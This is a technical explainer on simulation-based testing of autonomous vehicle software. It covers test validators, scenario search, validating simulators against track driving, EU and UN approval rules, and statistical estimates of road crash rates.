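| Destination | 180 metres ahead in the same lane |
| Time limit | 40 seconds of simulated time and 5 minutes of wall-clock time |

The parked car leaves only 1.7 metres of the lane free, so the ego vehicle has to cross the centre line. There is no oncoming traffic. Five validators judge the drive:

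| Validator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gap | At least 1 metre from the parked car at all times |
| Road edge | No corner of the ego vehicle leaves the road |
| Speed | Never above 8.33 metres per second (30 km/h) |
| Return | Whole vehicle back in its own lane 150 metres from the start |
| Destination | Within 2 metres of the destination before the time limit |

Suppose the current software aims to pass the parked car with a gap of 1.5 metres. A programmer reduces this to 1.1 metres so that the car moves less far into the opposite lane. The harness runs both versions with the same seed:

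| Log entry | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap falls below 1 metre | Never | 14.15 s |
| Smallest gap | 1.24 m at 14.80 s | 0.84 m at 14.80 s |
| Highest speed | 8.0 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| Fully back in its lane | 133 m from start | 132 m from start |
| Reaches destination | 24.30 s | 24.30 s |
| Verdict | Pass, smallest gap margin +0.24 m | Fail, smallest gap margin −0.16 m |

Both versions drove past the parked car 26 centimetres closer than planned, because the software received a position for the car that was 26 centimetres too far to the right. The validator used the car's true position. Without noise, the new version would have passed the test with 10 centimetres to spare. With noise, the position error exceeds 10 centimetres in the dangerous direction about 31% of the time, so the new version would fail the test with some seeds and pass it with others. The team should run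 the test with several seeds.

If the software stopped behind the parked car and waited, the gap, road edge and speed validators would all pass the drive, but the destination validator would fail it after 40 seconds. The wall-clock limit ends the test if a program hangs.

### Simulating first

CarOLO's programmers wrote tests like this before writing the software that had to pass them, an order of work they called "simulate first". DARPA's rules were often vague, so for each small stage of development the team turned a group of requirements into a *story card*. This was a one-page description of a situation, with a picture, the behaviour the team expected of the car, and measurable goals for individual modules. The work then proceeded as follows:

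1. The team designed a simulated drive and a real one from the card.
2. It wrote any validators that did not exist yet.
3. It added the new tests to the existing ones and ran them all. The old tests had to pass and the new ones had to fail.
4. Programmers changed the software in small steps until every test passed.
5. The team repeated the drive with the real car, and released the software as stable if it succeeded.

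The initial failure in the third step matters because a test that passes before anyone has written the function it covers is probably not testing anything.

The method resembles test-driven development, in which programmers write a test for each small function before writing the function. Unlike those tests, the simulated drives did not depend on how the software worked inside, so part of the team could write them without knowing the decision software in detail.

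It is hard to say how much the order of work contributed to Caroline's success, because no comparable team did it differently. In 2024, Birchler and colleagues were still unsure whether test-driven development suits simulation-based testing. A drive in CARLA that takes minutes gives programmers much slower feedback than Caroline's tests did. A sensible compromise is to develop against fast tests that use object lists and run the slower camera tests overnight.

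### From a code change to a report

When a CarOLO programmer submitted a change, a server fetched the complete source code and compiled it in a clean environment. It then ran tests of individual functions, while other tools checked for memory errors and recorded which lines of code the tests executed. The simulated drives took longer, so they ran in parallel on separate servers. The programmer received the results by email, and the whole team could see them on the project's website alongside the results for earlier versions.

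Programmers also ran the tests on their own computers before submitting anything. The second run on the server was still useful, because a programmer might have forgotten to submit a file.

The report has to be short enough to read. Berger and Rumpe mention that two navigation tests alone produced 12 megabytes of results per run, so another program had to summarise them. For a failed drive, a programmer mainly needs the name of the validator, the time and size of the violation, and the software version and seed to repeat the drive.

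Faults found on the road are harder to turn into tests. In *An Efficient Method for Testing Autonomous Driving Software against Nondeterministic Influences*, Minnerup (2017) points out that the engineer who has to fix the fault was often not in the car and has only the log and the test driver's description. Any fix may also change how the car behaves in situations it has already handled correctly.

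Caroline's qualifying runs for the Urban Challenge show both problems. In a test of merging into traffic, the car drove into the opposite lane. The team reproduced the situation in the simulator and found that barriers beside the course had narrowed the lane. The software had taken the barriers for stationary obstacles and tried to overtake them. After later changes, the car merged well but once waited so long that the judges demanded bolder driving. The team adjusted the settings, and on the next attempt the car failed to give way to oncoming traffic. The judges were satisfied after another adjustment.

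Running two simulated tests after every adjustment, one for excessive waiting and one for giving way, might have revealed the second mistake before the judges did. A team that adds a test for each fault gradually accumulates such opposing requirements.

### Varying scenarios and searching for failures

Minnerup cites the collision of a Google self-driving car with a bus, which shows why testers need to vary each scenario. The sensors had detected the bus and the car could have braked in time, but the engineers had not simulated that combination of movements.

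Trying every combination of settings soon takes too long. Suppose testers add an oncoming vehicle to the parked-car test and choose ten values for each of six settings, such as that vehicle's speed and distance. That makes a million drives, which would take about 116 days on one computer at 10 seconds each. Choosing combinations at random is simple, but most of them will be easy for the software to handle.

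A search program like the one in the *SimFusion* experiments chooses scenarios better because it keeps varying those with the smallest margins. It needs the margins because a pass or fail result does not show which of two passing drives came closer to failure. Searches can also return dozens of nearly identical failures with one cause, so testers should group failures before counting them.

Minnerup's method also varies what happens during a drive. It saves the complete state of the software partway through, then continues from that point several times with different sensor errors, steering errors or movements by other road users. If a failure depends on an error 20 seconds into a drive, the method does not have to simulate the first 20 seconds again for each attempt. It also skips states that closely resemble ones already explored. In Minnerup's experiments, the method found undesired behaviour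 more efficiently than random variation. However, it works only if the harness can save and restore all of that state, which is difficult for a large system made of many programs.

Testers can also calculate which situations to test. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) focused on the moment when a waiting car decides to go. For a car merging onto a main road, they used the car's acceleration and braking to calculate how far away an approaching vehicle must be for the merge to be safe. They then tested the software at distances near this value. Every test case had at least one safe way to drive, so an impossible situation could not explain a failure.

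The researchers found serious defects in all four open-source driving programs they tested, including Autoware, CARLA's autopilot and Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu develops. When merging from a standstill, Apollo crashed only within a narrow range of distances. The researchers calculated that merging was safe if the approaching vehicle was more than 59.5 metres away. Apollo waited when the distance was 85 metres or less and merged safely at 95 metres or more. At 90 metres, if the next vehicle ahead on the main road was also at least 90 metres away, Apollo set off just as the approaching vehicle arrived and hit its side.

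Li and colleagues argue that such defects are hard to find with random simulation. If testers chose both distances uniformly at random between 0 and 320 metres, at most 2.3% of combinations would fall in the dangerous range, so 100 tests would all miss it at least 10% of the time. Finding the range is not especially difficult with two settings, but the dangerous share usually shrinks as testers vary more settings.

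The researchers also argue that software that passes the most critical cases should pass the easier ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests. But in their own tests, Apollo behaved safely at the calculated limit of 59.5 metres and crashed at 90, where it had more room. When it approached the junction at 15 metres per second, it mostly merged when the other vehicle was 65 to 85 metres away, waited at 90 to 150 metres, and merged again from 160. The calculation is a good way to decide where to start testing, but software can behave too erratically for testers to skip the easier cases.

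### Choosing tests and deciding when to stop

Once a team has more scenarios than it can run after every change, it has to select some. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits et al., 2025) compared five programs that try to pick the tests most likely to fail. The competition used 32,580 completed tests of self-driving software, in 36 collections. The programs could learn from 80% of each collection and had to choose from the rest.

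On average, 80% of the tests chosen by the best program, ITS4SDC, failed, compared with 38% of randomly selected tests. ITS4SDC needed 65 seconds of simulation per failure, while random selection needed 156. Judging by these averages, it found roughly four-fifths of the available failures, although the competition did not score this. Another program, DRVN, reached 74% but selected only 14 tests on average, so it must have missed most of the failures.

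These results do not yet show that such programs work for nightly testing. All the tests in a collection ran with the same driving software and settings, so the programs learned where that version fails. After a code change, though, a team needs to find the tests whose results will change. The competition also counted every failing test as a separate fault, even though 50 tests in which the car leaves the road on similar bends may all fail because of the same defect. It therefore makes sense to use predictions to decide which tests run first, and still run the whole collection regularly.

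Engineers have no agreed rule for when a collection of scenarios is large enough. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes measuring this by damaging the messages between the software's modules. In the parked-car test, for example, the harness could delete the parked car from the object list for one second. If the damage changes the steering or braking commands in some drives but never causes a safety violation, Shin's method treats the scenarios as too easy and adds harder ones.

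The proposal has no experimental results yet. It may also be too strict, because good driving software should withstand some faults in any reasonable scenario. But a simple version is already useful. If a team deletes the parked car from the object list for the entire drive and the test still passes, something is wrong with the test.

### How verdicts go wrong

If a test uses only safety validators, a car that never moves can pass because it doesn't hit anything. The destination validator prevents this in the parked-car test, but excessive caution is often less obvious. Li and colleagues count it as a defect when a car doesn't merge even though the other vehicles are far enough away. Such a car may still reach its destination within a generous time limit, so tests should also measure how long it waits unnecessarily.

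Many thresholds are a developer's guess, though some come from the law, such as the 1.5 metres that German drivers must leave when overtaking a cyclist in town. The old software in the parked-car test would have failed by a centimetre if the required gap had been 1.25 metres instead of 1. Reporting the margin along with the verdict makes these guesses less harmful. Birchler and colleagues also warn in their roadmap that fixed safety measures may not match people's sense of what is safe. For example, people may find a gap of 1.24 metres generous at walking pace but frightening at 50 km/h.

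Assigning blame for a collision is another difficulty. Caroline's simulator did not determine who had caused one. Basarke and colleagues explain that Caroline's software was designed to stop the car early if another vehicle was on a collision course, so the other vehicle was always held responsible. But this assumes that the software worked as designed, which is what a test is supposed to check.

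A simulator crash can be recorded as a pass. If the gap validator starts as "passed" and changes only when the car comes too close, `hasPassed()` still returns true when the simulator crashes after one second. The harness therefore needs a third verdict, "invalid", for drives that did not finish properly. It should count these separately, because programmers will look for faults that do not exist if crashes are treated as failures, and a scenario that crashes the simulator every night can go unnoticed if they are ignored.

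### What developers struggle with

Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 robotics developers in November 2019 for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020). Of the 82, 69 had used simulation for testing. Forty-two of those had tried to automate the tests, and 33 of the 42 reported difficulties.

Many of the difficulties were mundane. Some simulators could not easily run without a graphical display, and one developer had to connect a monitor to the server before the tests would work. Another used a program to click the simulator's buttons. Cloud computers with suitable graphics processors were expensive. Changes to a simulator's programming interface broke existing tests. Developers also complained that they had to build scenarios by hand and could not repeat results exactly.

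The survey covered all kinds of robots and recruited people mainly through online forums and mailing lists, so its percentages may not apply to carmakers. Simulators have also improved since 2019. But a team choosing a simulator can still use the complaints as a checklist, and should try a few hundred unattended runs before committing to one. Afzal and colleagues describe crashed simulators that failed to save their logs or left programs running in the background. These programs can accumulate until no new test can start and somebody has to clear them by hand.

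## Checking the simulator against real driving

A validator checks only the drive that the simulator produced, so a test can pass just because the simulated brakes are stronger than the real car's. Developers therefore have to *validate* the simulator by measuring how closely it matches real driving for a particular purpose.

### Starting from the decision

*A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) points out that how good a simulation has to be depends on what engineers will use it for. *Simulations on Consumer Tests* (Block, Leschke and colleagues, 2014) likewise recommends deciding which engineering problem the simulation should address before building any models. In that paper, the problem was predicting how Volkswagen's automatic emergency braking would score in the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, a European consumer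 organisation.

The score depended mainly on how fast the car was still going when it hit the target. The simulation therefore had to model whatever affects that speed, such as the brakes, the road surface and the moment when the sensor detects the target. It did not need realistic three-dimensional graphics. Block and colleagues warn that an attempt to copy reality exactly can fail because it includes too many details that barely affect the result.

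A validation can then proceed in five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the simulation will support, for example whether to release new braking software for roads with a 50 km/h limit.
2. Choose the quantities that matter for it, such as the stopping distance.
3. Set a tolerance for each quantity and the number of runs.
4. Drive the scenarios several times on a track, record what the car and the other road users actually did, and simulate the same drives.
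5. Compare the results, and record the speeds, road surfaces and software versions for which the simulator stayed within the tolerance.

A team has to set the tolerance before it sees the results, because once it has measured a difference of 0.3 metres, it can easily persuade itself that 0.4 would be acceptable. The tolerance also has to be specific. In Schütt and colleagues' terminology, a criterion consists of a metric, a threshold and the period to which it applies, so "the speeds match well" would have to become something like "the speeds differ by less than 0.5 metres per second from the start of braking until the car stops".

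### Motion, timing and whole drives

Comparing only final results can miss two errors that cancel out. Suppose a real car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second, it stops after 20.6 metres. A simulated car that takes 0.4 seconds but brakes at 7.7 metres per second squared stops after the same distance. From 25 metres per second, however, the real car needs 52.1 metres to stop and the simulated one only 50.6.

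It is therefore worth making several comparisons:

| What to compare | How | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | Give the simulated car the steering and brake commands recorded on the track, and compare speeds and positions | Tyres with too much grip |
| Timing | Measure how long a sensor reading takes to produce a command, and a command to produce movement | A computing delay that lockstep hides |
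| Whole drive | Let the software drive in both worlds, and compare paths and smallest gaps | Small errors that grow as the software reacts to them |
| Verdict | Compare the result of every validator | A simulated pass that is a collision on the track |

If the software uses simulated sensor data, its perception needs a separate comparison as well.

Errors can arise where a simulator's parts connect, so checking each part separately is not enough. For example, accurate camera and vehicle models still give a wrong result if the harness renders each image from the car's previous position. In 2021, Schütt and colleagues knew of no established method for validating simulation models together with the mechanisms that connect them.

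### A braking test with numbers

Suppose a team's software brakes for a stationary obstacle and, in the simulator, stops 0.5 metres short of it on average. The team wants to know whether this safety margin would survive on the road. It decides in advance that the average simulated and real braking distances may differ by at most 0.25 metres. It then brakes six times from 15 metres per second in the simulator and six times on a dry track, and measures the distance from the brake command to standstill:

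| | Braking distances (m) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 16.0, 16.1, 16.1, 16.0, 16.2, 16.2 | 16.1 m | 0.09 m |
| Track | 16.2, 16.5, 16.3, 16.8, 16.4, 16.2 | 16.4 m | 0.23 m |

The obstacle is 16.6 metres from the point where braking starts. With the braking distances measured on the track, the car would have stopped only 0.2 metres short on average, and in the fourth run it would have hit the obstacle. If real braking distances follow a normal distribution with the same average and spread as the track runs, about 19% of stops would end in a collision.

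The simulator also fails the team's own test, because the averages differ by 0.3 metres. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 0.06 to 0.54 metres. A cautious team would accept the simulator only if the whole interval lay within the tolerance. Some teams instead accept the simulator if the difference is not statistically significant. That rule rewards teams for making fewer runs, because they are then less likely to find a significant difference.

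Based on the track runs, there is a 99% chance that the next real stop will be shorter than about 17.2 metres, so the simulated car should stop at least 1.1 metres short of the obstacle. The team could reduce this margin by correcting the simulator. An average difference of 0.3 metres could come from a missing delay of 20 milliseconds or from simulated brakes that are about 2% too strong, and the recorded speeds would help the team tell which. Even a perfect correction of the average would leave a required margin of about 0.8 metres, because real stops vary more than simulated ones. The team would also need new track runs to check the correction, since it fitted the model to the old ones.

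### Simulated failures on a real track

Teams need to know both how closely the simulated car's path matches the real one and how often the simulated and real tests give the same pass-or-fail result. A path error of 20 centimetres can change the result if the car passes a pedestrian with only 10 centimetres to spare, while an error of 5 metres on an empty road may not.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated and real driving. They used a Lincoln sedan running version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They used lidar scans and photographs to build a detailed copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator.

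In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the pause lasted. A drive counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Of 1,294 simulated drives, about 2% were unsafe.

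The researchers chose seven of these drives and repeated them on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road:

| Result in the simulator | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with similar cases that were unsafe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car drove unsafely in 62.5% of track runs of scenarios it had failed in simulation, hitting the dummy in one of them, and drove safely in 93.3% of runs of scenarios it had passed. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests. If only 2% of randomly chosen drives were unsafe on the track too, eight of them would have had a 15% chance of revealing any failure. Choosing well saves a lot of work, because setting up the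 track tests took about eight people half a day.

The percentages are much less certain. With five unsafe runs out of eight, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 86%, and because the eight runs repeated two test cases, they provide less information than eight different cases would. The researchers also picked the passes deliberately, so 93.3% does not estimate how often a simulated pass is right in general.

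Individual drives in the simulator and on the track matched poorly. In one test case, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Part of the variation arose because the track platform could not start automatically, so somebody started it by hand when a countdown ended.

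To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the pedestrian's actual timing from that run. They compared the car's paths with the *Skorokhod metric*, which gives the largest deviation between two timed paths. A path that is 1 metre out at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, scores 1. The real and simulated paths differed by an average of 5.1 to 10.9, depending on the run, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7. A second measure, which averages the deviation over the whole drive, gave 0.9 to 1.4 between real and simulated paths. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly.

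Proving safety depends on the largest deviation between the real car's path and its simulated path. If the real car never strays more than 2 metres from its simulated path, a simulated drive that keeps 3 metres more than the required distance must also be safe on the road. None of the seven chosen test cases had more than 3.45 metres to spare, which is less than even the smallest measured deviation. By this strict standard, the simulator could not guarantee that any of the cases would be safe, although 14 of the 15 track runs were. The researchers also conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough for guarantees about the real car.

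A smaller deviation between the simulated and real paths did not mean that the safety verdicts agreed. For one test case, the simulator predicted that the car would drive unsafely. The car did hit the dummy in the run with the largest deviation, 10.9, but another run of the same test case deviated by only 5.1 and ended safely.

A simulator can predict a test's outcome correctly but get the cause wrong. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run of the same test case, it detected the dummy but kept switching between giving way and going ahead. Both runs match the simulator's verdict, but a programmer who fixed only one of these faults would still have an unsafe car. Validation should therefore compare the software's logs from simulated and real runs, as well as the verdicts.

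### Scaled cars and realism percentages

Comparing simulated with real driving is cheaper with small model cars, and a crash does little harm. In 2022, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small-scale car with its digital twin and found that some but not all test results carried over to the physical car. Such results are useful for studying test methods, but they do not validate a simulator of a full-size car, which has different tyres, brakes, sensors and speeds.

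Developers sometimes summarise their own comparisons in one figure. In 2025, the driverless truck company Waabi announced that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on how closely simulated trucks followed the paths of real ones. Such a figure means little without its definition. An error of 0.3% of the distance travelled is 9 centimetres after 30 metres, which could be enough to change the result of a close test, and 3 metres after a kilometre if nothing corrects it.

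The percentage of drives that get the same pass or fail verdict in simulation and in reality is a different measure. As in the comparison of simple and detailed simulators, it can be high simply because most drives pass. The fivefold drop in rejected synthetic tests that Wayve reported measures how many of the generated tests were usable. To judge a realism figure, a reader needs to know which scenarios it covers, how large the worst error was, and how well the simulator did on the drives that failed in reality.

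### What the European Union requires

Since 2022, the EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles that let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they can show that it is credible. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how. For each *toolchain*, meaning the combination of simulation programs a manufacturer uses, the manufacturer has to

- state the purpose of the tests and the limits of the models,
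- justify the tolerance between simulation and reality for that purpose,
- find out which inputs affect the results most by varying them,
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add suitable safety margins,
- make sure it can repeat simulations that contain randomness exactly,
- store every version of the toolchain whose results it used for the approval,
- explain why it trusts the skills of the people who validate and use the simulator.

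Manufacturers can validate the vehicle, sensor and environment models separately or together. The regulation suggests measures such as detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and the moment when braking starts. All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses. The authority may also carry out its own physical tests.

The regulation does not set a numerical tolerance, which is reasonable because an error of 30 centimetres matters more in a car park than on an empty motorway. In the braking example, a manufacturer could keep its imperfect simulator if it required a simulated margin of 1.1 metres and explained why. But the manufacturer also chooses the measures and the validation scenarios, so the result depends heavily on whether the authority has enough expertise to challenge those choices. The manufacturer also judges its own team's expertise,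 and the authority may not substitute its own judgement.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the part on credibility unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards approving vehicles with this feature in unlimited numbers. Until then, the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles had allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

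### United Nations rules and national differences

A United Nations working group developed the *New Assessment/Test Method*, which combines several kinds of evidence so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, lists them as audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023) dates the revised guidelines to April 2023.

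These are guidelines, but binding rules are now close. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a framework with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It has two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The *UN Regulation* is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, and the *Global Technical Regulation* is for countries, including the United States, that write the agreed rules into their own law.

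The UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Individual countries can also decline to apply it.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that manufacturers must show that their track and road tests are credible, as well as their simulations. Including physical tests in this requirement makes sense given the trouble Fremont and colleagues had with their hand-started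 dummy.

London explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global rules require manufacturers to document numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The rules don't set a level of fidelity, requiring only that it be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and so benefits from strict rules, but this description closely matches what the EU already requires. Shortly before the vote, a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) sought to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain.

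Much will depend on how authorities interpret these general requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party was still discussing a revised guidance document in September 2026. Industry groups are also looking for common measures. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (prostep ivip, 2025) proposes credibility levels for both managers and simulation engineers, and calls them a step towards a comprehensive standard.

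The United States does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls. The UN vote does not change this by itself. A country that signed the treaty is expected to start adopting all or part of the rules, but can notify the UN that it will not. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft rules were technically feasible and whether they conflicted with US standards. A summary by the law firm Sidley, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), points out that the draft contains few explicit performance limits.

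In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not set a procedure for validating simulators. Britain is a party to the treaty behind the UN Regulation, so the UN's credibility requirements could apply there too.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation China is writing builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in all these markets may have to present the same track comparison in several forms.

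### When a validation expires

A validation applies to particular versions of the simulator, the car and the driving software. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), an older EU law on vehicle approval in general, already covers changes to the simulator. It requires the manufacturer to report any change to a mathematical model or its software that is likely to invalidate the validation report, and the authority can then demand a new validation.

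Not every change requires a team to repeat everything:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New simulator version | Re-simulate all the stored track drives |
| New tyres, brakes or vehicle weight | Vehicle motion, with new track runs |
| New or relocated sensors | Sensor data, timing and whole drives |
| New computer in the car | Timing and whole drives |
| New driving software | Whole drives, and motion if the car now brakes or steers harder |
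| New region | Road surfaces, markings, weather and the behaviour of other road users |

Teams can easily overlook the need to revalidate a simulator when the driving software changes, because the simulator itself has not changed. Suppose the old software never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, and the team validated the simulator only with that software. If the new version brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it uses a part of the tyre model that nobody has compared with a real car.

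Updates to the simulator are the easiest changes to check, because the team can keep the recordings of its track drives and simulate the same drives again automatically. The team should run this comparison even when the developers call an update minor. For example, the earlier change in the default length of CARLA's physics steps could alter a car's motion even if the scenario stayed the same. EU rules allow manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, so a careful comparison of braking distances can remain valid when a car gets a new camera.

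### Cases too dangerous to drive

Simulation is most valuable for situations too dangerous to create on a track, such as a child running in front of a car on an icy road. But this danger also means that nobody can check the simulator against real driving in those situations. If the simulator matches a real car in a hundred gentle stops on dry asphalt, that is only weak evidence that it will simulate a skid accurately, because tyres behave differently once they lose their grip.

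In the experiment by Fremont and colleagues, the simulator found a second group of unsafe drives, in which the pedestrian set off late. The researchers did not select any of these for testing on the track because the equipment made them harder to reproduce, so the results do not show whether those predicted failures were real.

The EU regulation requires enough validation scenarios for the simulation toolchain to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validated range, but comparisons inside that range cannot prove that it will. The regulation also requires manufacturers to look for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. This search can expose obviously wrong results but not plausible errors.

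Teams can use dummies and foam cars to stage real near misses and even collisions at moderate speeds. If a test only checks whether the car avoids a crash, the simulator doesn't need to reproduce the crash itself, so the comparison with real driving can end at the moment of contact.

The team can also split a dangerous situation into parts that are safe to test. For example, it can measure emergency braking on an empty icy track, and test separately whether the car detects a child-sized dummy beside the road. Separate tests miss faults that occur only in combination, such as the effect of hard braking on the cameras. A few combined tests at low speed would reveal some of these faults.

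Increasing the difficulty gradually shows whether the simulator becomes less accurate towards the edge of what the team can test. Suppose it underestimates the braking distance by 0.1 metres at 10 metres per second, 0.3 at 15 and 0.7 at 20. The error grows faster than the speed, so it would be unsafe to assume that it is still 0.7 metres at 30 metres per second. If the error instead stays close to 1% of the braking distance at all three speeds, extrapolating to slightly higher speeds is easier to justify, as long as the tyres do not start to slide.

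Recordings of real accidents and near misses offer a further check, because they include situations that no test team would create on purpose. If the simulator cannot reproduce a recorded skid with the same steering and brake commands, the team has found a fault in its model. Such recordings are scarce, though, and rarely include the exact grip of the road. Several grip values might reproduce the same skid, so the team should run new tests with all of them and rely on a pass only if the car avoids a collision every time.

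## Using simulated results as evidence of safety on the road

Even if a team has checked its simulator against real driving and its software passes every simulated test, the team still can't say how often the car would crash on public roads. To estimate the crash rate, it has to work out how much evidence a run of passes provides, how often each tested situation occurs in real traffic, and what share of failures the simulator misses.

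### What a record without failures proves

As with repeated runs of one test, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* after *n* independent passes is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n* when *n* is large, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to road miles. They treated every mile as a test and took the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the standard to meet. If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death and *C* is the confidence required, the necessary distance is

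*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

At the human rate, about three people would die over 275 million miles, so a car no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. If one person died along the way, the distance needed for the same level of confidence would rise to about 435 million miles.

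It takes even longer to measure the rate precisely, or to show that the car is better than human drivers. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a record without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
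| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by road testing alone before they release a car. They list simulation among the methods that could supplement road testing, but expect some uncertainty to remain whichever methods developers use.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the calculation after a member of a system safety mailing list complained that it rested on "simplistic assumptions". The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate. Strigini considers the conclusion correct for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

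Every software release breaks that assumption. Strictly speaking, the count of test miles then restarts from zero, unless the team can argue that the old miles still apply to the new version. An advantage of simulation is that a team can run the new version through all the old scenarios overnight.

### Why simulated miles cannot simply be added

It would be wrong to add simulated miles to a car's road record, even though computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating 275 million of them. At 25 miles per hour, that distance takes 11 million hours, so 10,000 computers running in real time would finish in about 46 days.

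Repeating a mile in a deterministic simulator adds no new information. Developers also choose which miles to simulate. A million miles of empty motorway would reveal almost nothing about how the software treats pedestrians. A thousand miles with a pedestrian stepping out at every corner would reveal much more, but no real car drives in such traffic, so those miles would greatly overstate the crash rate on real roads. Passing a simulated test is evidence of safety on the road only if the software would also pass the same test there.

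### Building a failure rate from scenarios

A better method is to estimate separately how often each kind of situation occurs on the road and how often the software fails in it:

failures per mile = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per mile × probability of failure).

The first factor comes from recorded driving or crash statistics, and the second from simulation. Here is an example with invented numbers:

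| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles | Probability of failure | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in closely | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Oncoming car crosses the centre line | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.11 |

The software would fail about once in 9 million miles. The rarest scenario contributes the most, and its frequency is also the hardest to estimate. Suppose the figure of 0.5 comes from two encounters in 4 million miles of recordings. Per million miles, the 95% interval then runs from 0.06 to 1.8 encounters, and the total from about 0.07 to 0.24 failures. The team needs more recordings from the road to narrow this range, because running more simulations does not improve the estimate of how often the scenario occurs.

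Some situations fit two descriptions, such as a pedestrian stepping out just as another car cuts in, and the team has to avoid counting them twice. A situation missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. The probabilities of failure also depend on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

The settings within a scenario vary too. Most drivers who cut in leave plenty of room, so tests that copy real traffic consist almost entirely of easy cases. *Importance sampling* runs the dangerous cases more often than they occur in real traffic and corrects for this afterwards.

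Let *f*(*x*) be how often a combination of settings *x* occurs on the road, and *g*(*x*) how often it occurs in the tests. After *n* tests,

estimated probability of failure = (1 / *n*) × sum over the failed tests of *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*).

A failure in a situation that the tests include 1,000 times too often therefore counts as only a thousandth of a failure.

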